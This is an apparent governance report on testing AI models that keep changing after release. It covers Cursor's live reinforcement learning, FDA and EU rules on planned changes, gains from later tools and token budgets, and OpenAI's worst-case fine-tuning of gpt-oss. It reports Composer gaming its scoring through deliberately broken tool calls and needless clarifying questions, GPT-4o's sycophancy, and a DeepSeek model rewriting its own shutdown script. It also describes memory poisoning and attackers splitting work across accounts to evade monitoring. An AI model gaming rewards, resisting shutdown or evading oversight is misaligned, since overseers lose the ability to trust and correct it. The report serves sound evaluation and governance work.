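In continual learning in the strict sense, a model's weights change while it is working, so there may be no fixed version to test. General-purpose language models did not usually work this way in mid-2026. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes them as largely static, because learning a new task tends to make a model worse at old ones. Continual learning is further along in some narrower products. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature that MVTec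 developed for industrial image recognition. For language models, *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way for a model to keep updating its weights while the released file stays the same. If developers adopted it, a matching fingerprint on the file would no longer show that the model behaves as it did in the test.

Stored memory changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. An assistant with memory saves notes about a user or a task and reads them in later sessions. Such memory was already in commercial use by April 2025, when OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update included changes to how ChatGPT used memory.

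### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The first model Cursor trained on live feedback was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified version of the scoring. The model gains 0.75 points when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four.

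This method requires reactions to the current checkpoint, because reactions to an older one are evidence about a different model. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each checkpoint and gather users' reactions to it. The model it released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, which can edit files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can ship a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Before releasing each one, they run automated tests to check that it is not significantly worse than the last. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. They mention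 no tests for dangerous abilities.

The training also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor caught this second habit through monitoring and changed the scoring.

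Jackson and Trapani's team argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use, because real users object to faults that a benchmark doesn't penalize. This is probably true of faults that annoy people, but it doesn't hold for faults they enjoy, such as the flattery that GPT-4o learned partly from users' ratings.

### Why tests tied to versions fail

Between release and retirement, a checkpoint accumulates benchmark results, a red-team review and sometimes an outside body's approval. *In-Cell Learning* points out that these all apply to one exact set of weights, and calls the loss of this certification the main drawback of continual learning, ahead of computing time. At Cursor's fastest pace, more than thirty newer checkpoints could go into service during a one-week test, so the evaluators would be reporting on a model no longer in use.

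A test result from an earlier checkpoint would still be somewhat informative, since each checkpoint is usually similar to the one before. But it becomes less informative with every update, at an uneven rate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that further training can improve a model's abilities while altering safety properties that developers had established. This training could accidentally weaken the model's refusal training, or a malicious user could feed the model harmful examples. An overseer therefore needs a rule for deciding when the model differs too much from the version that evaluators tested.

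### Thirty small updates

Suppose a rule requires a full test whenever an update raises a model's risk score by 10%. If the developer makes thirty updates that each raise the score by 1%, the score rises by about 35% in total (1.01³⁰ − 1) without triggering a test. At one update every five hours, this would take just over six days.

The rule is flawed because it compares each version with the one before it. If it instead compared each version with the last one that had a full test, the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth updates would each trigger a test.

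| Update | Rise since previous version | Rise since last fully tested version | Rise since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 1% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 10th | 1% | 10.5% (test) | 10.5% |
| 20th | 1% | 10.5% (test) | 22.0% |
| 30th | 1% | 10.5% (test) | 34.8% |

The change also makes the measurement more practical. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests, a developer using the standard sample-size formula would need about 7.7 million answers from each version to detect a 1% relative rise, to 2.02%, but roughly 80,000 to detect a 10% rise, to 2.2%. That is still a lot to collect every five hours, so a developer might check some measures daily and less demanding ones on every update.

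The better rule still allows the model to become 35% riskier, because each test resets the point of comparison. If evaluators approve each increase because it is only about 10%, the risk can grow indefinitely. Evaluators need a second limit, fixed at launch, to stop this.

A limit on the score also fails to catch a danger that nobody measures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. Separate limits for each serious risk would stop an improvement in one from hiding that another has worsened, but they would still miss unmeasured dangers.

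### The FDA's plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a version of this problem with medical software. It evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change normally needs a new submission. In December 2022 Congress allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

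The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

- The **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also says how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way.
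- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, since both comparisons are needed in the thirty-update example. If a change fails its test because of a problem with the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

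The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing appreciably more real emergencies. If the retrained version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can install it, update the label and tell users without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained monitor can also predict when a patient will become unstable. The plan did not include this ability or any way to test it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before offering this feature.

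Real manufacturers use the plans in much the same way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

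However, only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *AEGIS* reports that manufacturers generally lock the models in their devices after authorisation. The plans therefore offer some experience of occasional, controlled updates but very little of continuous learning. The FDA will consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

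### The European rule on planned changes

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial when the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

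The Act gives much less guidance than the FDA on what such a plan should contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. A provider might write "periodic retraining on user data" and argue that this covers almost any change. The EU has also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so there are few examples of how strictly assessors will read the exception.

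The exception for planned changes does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to keep assessing them, and those providers decide for themselves which changes are material. Anyone applying the Act to training like Cursor's would therefore find its rule on planned changes in a different part from its provisions on the most capable models.

### How far the comparison with devices holds

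A medical device that uses software to diagnose a disease has a defined use, and its manufacturer can count how often the software is right because doctors can establish whether each patient had the disease. A general model has no defined set of uses, and for some dangers, such as scheming, there is no agreed right answer to grade it against. Training that makes a model better at writing code could also make it better at breaking into computers, even if nobody planned this or checked for it.

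The patient monitor's new ability becomes a regulatory matter because the manufacturer wants to offer it. But users of a general model can discover and use an ability that the developer has never announced, so a rule triggered by a new product claim would apply too late. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* identifies the same weakness even for medical devices, since a plan covers only the changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

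The comparison works better for narrow models. Cursor could write a plan for Tab fairly easily, because Tab has one task and a clear measure of success. For a general model, a plan that limits the training process could be more useful than one that lists the results. It could state which data the developer may train on, how much training the developer may do before the next full test, and which test results would block an update. The developer would still need to look for abilities the plan doesn't cover. *Thomson* (2026), on continual learning in advanced models, recommends measuring changes since the starting checkpoint in both the abilities that training targeted and those it did not.

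### What a developer can do

The developer can freeze a checkpoint for full testing while the live model continues to change. This gives evaluators a fixed model without any loss to users, but the results apply to the live model only while the two remain similar. The results are much stronger if the developer also freezes the live model during the test. Cursor would lose some improvement in that time, because its method needs fresh reactions to the current checkpoint. Freezing both is easier to justify for a model near a dangerous-capability threshold than for one that completes lines of code.

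Automated tests on every update can cover the time between full tests. Cursor already runs such tests for quality within its five-hour cycle, so a short set of safety tests looks feasible. They would have to include some questions the developer never uses in training, or the model could learn to pass them without becoming safer. These tests will mostly catch sudden failures. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) puts it, "a successful single update is not evidence of sustained assurance", so the developer also needs limits on the total change since the last full test and since launch. A risk score can miss things, so it also makes sense to limit the amount of training between full tests.

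The last safeguard is rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. The developer keeps the most recent fully tested checkpoint ready to run, decides in advance which results would trigger a rollback, and practises the switch. It also has to record which checkpoint produced each answer. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell which of the week's thirty versions caused an incident. Rolling back does not repair other models already trained on the faulty version's output, which may have picked up the fault.

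Restoring old weights does not remove a bad memory. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and if the assistant saves them in its notes, they can affect later sessions. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends versioning memories and weights separately, so that a developer can restore either one and investigators can tell which led to a harmful decision. Evaluators usually cannot test every user's memory, but they can test the model with a range of long and deliberately corrupted histories as well as with an empty one. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a new account might comply after months of notes describing the user as a trusted expert.

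## Estimating what a tested model can gain from later tools and computing power

Even if a developer freezes a model's weights, reports its version honestly and leaves its memory switched off, people may get much more out of it a year after its release test by writing better instructions, connecting it to new tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. If such gains can take a model past a danger threshold, they falsify the fourth claim in the discrete-release assumption, that abilities stay roughly fixed after launch. Evaluators can't test with tools that nobody has built yet, so they have to estimate how much a model could gain and leave a safety margin.

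### How the same weights come to do more

The easiest change is a better prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step, or showing it a few solved examples, can immediately improve its answers. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small prompt change that improved an agent's performance in several environments without further training.

Users can give a model new tools and better scaffolding. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model, with one planning, others doing the work and another checking it. Users can also pay for more computation per answer, usually counted in tokens. The model can then reason for longer, or make many attempts from which a person or program picks the best.

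Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it costs so little compared with the original training that evaluators should count it among the later gains.

| Change | Who can make it to a model that the developer hosts |
|---|---|
| Better prompts | Any user |
| Tools, scaffolding and teams of agents | Any API user who can write or download the software |
| More computation per answer | Any paying user, within the developer's limits |
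| Fine-tuning | The developer, and users if the developer offers it |
| Training the model to reason for longer, or to work with a particular scaffold | The developer |

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds in 2026, suspect that developers gain an advantage by training a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic can with Claude and Claude Code. Developers may not keep that advantage to themselves, since Claude Code's scaffold accidentally leaked in March.

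### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator and a better prompt improve different test scores, which makes their benefits hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. Calculating it takes four steps:

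1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the score again with the improvement added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second, fine-tuned copy picked the one it rated most likely to be right. With this method, a small model beat one trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning used only about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

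Most of the reviewed improvements were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The cost of running the model rose sharply for some improvements and not at all for others.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results they used often gave only a lower limit. Researchers may also have chosen benchmarks on which their methods did well. A high figure can mean that extra training does little for a task. One estimate for a maths benchmark was 1.2 million, which the team did not believe. For some agents the measure is meaningless, because no amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web. The review also covers models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

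*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in August 2025, gives a newer estimate. It compared early reasoning models with their likely predecessors on science and maths questions and put the gain at a factor of about 10, within a range from 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training and the longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally, which would make each worth a factor of about three. Users can buy more thinking but can't redo the training.

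### What a larger token budget adds

The best recent evidence concerns hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

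An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Both criminals and evaluators could afford many such attempts. At the average price, running 71 tasks five times each would cost an evaluator about $3,500 per model.

AISI followed this up in July with *More compute, more capability*, which expresses the effect as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. When AISI described the task suite in an earlier report, its longest task was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure probably involves some extrapolation.

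The rise occurs because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need, and an hour-long task takes millions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a reader may mistake the resulting failures for a lack of ability. AISI's simulated attack on a large network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test that keeps the same limit becomes less informative with each generation.

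In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much more inference compute than usual on five public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
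| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two small gains in software are weak evidence about ability at much higher budgets, because neither limit even doubled. The HealthBench result is stronger evidence, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

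Feedback seems to explain part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. AISI's hacking tests also gave models this feedback, which is reasonably realistic because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. More tokens may help less with making a biological weapon, where feedback is much slower and less certain, but a test of medical advice is not enough to establish that.

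### Whether elaborate scaffolding still helps strong models

For ordinary software work, an elaborate scaffold now seems to help a strong model little more than a simple one does. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a basic loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, in 50.7% of statistical resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a minimal agent that solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs.

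Strong models may leave fewer mistakes for a scaffold to correct. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, and the benefit shrank as the weaker model improved. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly found that teams of agents added less once the single agent was already good. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial reasoning that could be divided into parts, but up to 70% worse on planning that had to be done step by step.

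Other results make it risky to treat this as a general rule. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and tested five models with three scaffolds on general office-assistant tasks. The prediction failed. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, by 28 points. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the others, which may explain some of the gap.

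Studies also disagree about how much scaffolds matter compared with models. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) attributes 45% of the explained variation in scientific agents' results to the model, and less than 2% to the scaffold and the wording of tool descriptions. In *MASEval* (2026), the choice of scaffolding framework mattered about as much as the choice among models of similar strength. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of up to about 100 compared with one particular general-purpose scaffold. The studies probably disagree partly because they included different models and scaffolds.

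Evaluators testing for danger should care less about the average effect than about the best result anyone could get. *ReCreate* (2026) describes five scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147, and the five together solved 184. An evaluator who used only the best one would have missed a fifth of the problems the model could solve. Some of the extra successes may be luck, since running one scaffold five times would also solve a few more. But people have spent years improving scaffolds for popular tasks such as software repair, so better scaffolds may help more on a dangerous task that few people have tried to automate.

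### A margin of four and a tool worth five

Developers have sometimes measured the distance to a danger threshold in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and evaluators judge a model to be at 25, a factor of four below it. Six months after release, somebody publishes a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of five for the dangerous task. With the tool, the model performs the task like one at 25 × 5 = 125 units, which is above the threshold, although its weights have not changed since the test.

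A larger token budget could do this without any new tool. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting computation per answer (inference) into training compute:

**equivalent gain in training compute ≈ (increase in computation per answer)^0.7**

AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20. With an exponent of 0.7, the rule gives a gain of about 8 (20^0.7), which is twice the margin. The research behind the rule supports exponents from 0.5 to 1, and even 0.5 gives a gain of about 4.5, still above the margin. The rule stops working once a model can no longer make use of more computation.

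The tool and the larger budget together may improve performance by less than a factor of 40, the product of their separate gains, because they may correct some of the same mistakes. Suppose the model fails 40 tasks out of 100, and either change alone would fix 20 of them. Together they would fix 40 if these are different tasks, but only 20 if they are the same ones. Davidson and colleagues expected combined gains to fall well below the product for this kind of reason, though they had too little data to check. In one case they reviewed, fine-tuning on scientific text gave a gain of about a factor of 5 on school-level maths problems, and adding a vote among many answers raised this only to about 6.

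The true figure can also be higher than the product. AISI's agents could use 50 million tokens because they had software that summarised their earlier work when it no longer fitted in the model's memory. The budget would probably have helped little without this software, which would itself help little on a short task.

Each gain is specific to the task and model on which it was measured. A tool that produces a fivefold gain in mathematics could produce none in chemistry. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements therefore gives neither a reliable estimate of their combined effect nor a safe upper limit on it, so evaluators who are worried about a combination have to test it.

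### How a tester can allow for later gains

Evaluators can first allow for later gains by eliciting as much capability as possible during the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Its examples include more computation, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. An evaluator could test the model with the developer's own scaffold, a simple loop and a scaffold built for the dangerous task, then report the best score and how many tasks the model solved with at least one of the three. The result is only a lower limit on what the model will be able to do later.

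The second is to plot the score against the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a curve is still rising by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

**growth per tenfold increase = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2**

If a model solves 57% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, its score is growing by 3 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If that trend continued, a budget of 500 million tokens might bring the score to about 70%. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below one point per tenfold increase weak. All ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still growing faster than that at 50 million tokens, so even this budget did not show the most they could do. A low score that has stopped rising with more tokens is much better evidence of safety than the same score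 still rising, provided that the tasks were not too easy or the scaffold too poor to use the extra tokens.

The next step is to state a safety margin. The Code requires companies to build such margins into their risk tiers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. One way, suggested by Davidson and colleagues, is to act at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous, for example by counting a task as passed at a lower success rate.

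A margin meant for later tools can easily end up covering weak elicitation as well. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 discussion of the company's safety policy, an Anthropic employee conceded that its tests had significantly under-elicited the models, but argued that the risk was still low because the models were so far from the thresholds. This is a fair defence, but any part of the margin that makes up for weak elicitation is unavailable for later tools. If the evaluators in the example had missed a factor of two, their margin of four would have left only a factor of two for later tools.

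To choose the size of a margin, evaluators could take a model they tested a year ago and retest it with today's tools and budgets. The difference in results would show how much a year of outside progress had improved the model's performance on the tasks that matter. The retest should include scaffolds written by newer models, since *AI4AI at Test-Time* shows that such scaffolds can bring an older model closer to the level of its successors.

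That measurement would also help set an expiry date for the result. If later tools double a model's effective compute every six months, a fourfold margin lasts a year, or only six months if the evaluators missed a factor of two. Anthropic used to retest its most capable model every three months to account for progress in fine-tuning, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. It later moved to a six-month interval, and has revised the policy since, including in May 2026.

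Testers can also state the conditions under which a result holds. METR concluded from its tests of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain risks. When OpenAI offered it GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could check whether the new model was still an incremental development, including whether its tools, design or training had changed in ways that mattered for risk. A release report could set similar conditions for later gains by stating the largest token budget and the kinds of tools its conclusion covers.

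### Ord's argument and the reply for hosted models

Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that using much more computation per answer could undermine rules based on training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer. Regulators could count this computation toward the threshold, but they would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself, which is much harder. Ord suggested a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, and accepted that this would make the rules more complicated.

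Ord also described two limits on the danger. Many techniques plateaued, so a user could not buy unlimited ability. The expense would restrict how many people could use a model at full strength and make stolen or published weights less useful. For hacking, both limits now look weaker than they did in early 2025, because performance on the shorter tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens, and an attempt of that size cost about $10.

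The best reply to concern about later gains is that a developer can monitor a hosted model and withdraw it. Every token passes through the developer's servers, so staff can look for very long runs and lower usage limits. Davidson and colleagues described API access as reversible for this reason. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 account of industry practice, lists reversibility among the factors that affect when companies need to test.

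The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone notices the gain in time. A user's scaffold runs on the user's own computer, so the developer sees the requests but not necessarily the plan that connects them. A careful attacker can divide the work among several accounts, and the first clear sign of a new ability may be a successful attack. Withdrawing a model also takes time. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after recognising the problem.

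It is therefore reasonable to give a hosted model a smaller margin, or to treat its test result as valid for longer, if its developer monitors long runs and regularly tests the model with new public tools. A developer that does neither should not get either allowance. This reasoning does not apply to models with published weights, because nobody can monitor or recall every copy, so the release test has to allow for all later gains in advance.

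## Testing before an open-weight release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer's last chance to decide against release is just before publication. A single pre-release test therefore suits an open-weight release better than any other kind of launch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could roll back its sycophantic update to GPT-4o but could not recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce child sexual abuse material. People discovered this only after the model's release, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

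Two of the four claims in the discrete-release assumption hold better for an open-weight release than for a hosted model. Publication is a single act with a date, and the published file stays the same, so anyone can check its digital fingerprint against that of the file the evaluators tested. The claim that little harm is possible before launch is no more reliable than it is for closed models. The claim that abilities stay roughly fixed fails more severely than for any other kind of release, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model as well as give it new tools. One test before publication therefore has to cover every later modification.

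### What people can change

Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers and do not come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. A test of the hosted service would have measured the lower rate, but people who download such a model get it without the filters.

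Refusal training is part of the weights, but it is easy to undo. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open models to disable their safeguards. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally weaken its safeguards.

Few people have the skill and hardware to modify the largest models. But as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, one well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users. Evaluators should therefore test against the best-equipped attacker they consider plausible, not the typical user.

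Tse and colleagues also recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They would weigh a model's abilities, who is likely to misuse it and the conditions of its use against society's capacity to withstand harm, which depends on factors such as cyber defences and checks on synthetic DNA orders. This is realistic, since the same model is less dangerous to a well-defended society. But the guide doesn't give a formula for weighing these factors, so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same model, and a developer could choose the more convenient answer.

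### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a similar model from scratch.

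The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, with little or no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept a harder set of professional challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

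The team compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With gpt-oss before the extra training | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better on professional challenges, but within the margin of error |
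| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the rest | Equal or worse on every test |
| With other open models | Level or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |
| With human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No expert scores, but it solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

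OpenAI also ran four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights of the ordinary version but not the fine-tuned ones.

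This test was unusually thorough. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. But Wallace's team explained why a real attacker might do better. The team used small training sets and simple scaffolding, and did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

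The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The others might also have improved with fine-tuning, so the study probably errs on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added to the risk from existing open models.

The comparison with o3 may instead understate the open model's risk. In biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from it with clever prompts. A real attacker using o3 would also have to avoid OpenAI's monitoring and account bans, which don't exist for a downloaded model. An open model with a slightly lower score could therefore be more useful to an attacker than o3.

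gpt-oss was also easy to judge on hacking. It was so far from completing the simulated networks that somewhat better elicitation would probably not have changed the conclusion. For a model near the threshold, the same shortfall in elicitation could change it. The test also needed a margin for later tools and computing power, because a bad result from a retest after release would come too late.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

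A model would pass a worst-case test more easily if it had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. According to a later review by Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training, and the resulting models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that studies of this kind found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and Casper are lead authors on both the 2025 paper and the review, so the review is not independent evidence.

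The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer, and anyone who runs open weights can connect them to a search engine. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Whether filtering can work for hacking is less clear, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI's experience suggests that removing only part of the data achieves little. The company roughly halved several sets of biological data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

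Other researchers have tried to give trained models safeguards that further training can't easily remove. They often report that these safeguards withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that prominent defences are still brittle. Progress is also hard to judge because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to address this by testing 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

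A determined attacker may succeed even against a model that resists thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training data could be harder. An evaluator should therefore try to restore knowledge the model appears to lack before giving the developer credit for its absence, and should give almost no credit for refusals.

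### How far open models trail closed ones

The risk from a release depends partly on how close open models are to the most capable closed ones. The best recent measurements concern hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that the gap was broadly unchanged. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had earlier estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 8 months behind on a wider set of subjects.

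| Open model | Test | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attack on a simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Attacks on three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the publication of the weights |

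These figures probably overstate the gap slightly, because AISI did not try every way of getting more out of the open models. But they are measured from the release dates of closed models, so they leave out anything stronger that companies were keeping in-house. They also don't cover biology, where the gap could be quite different.

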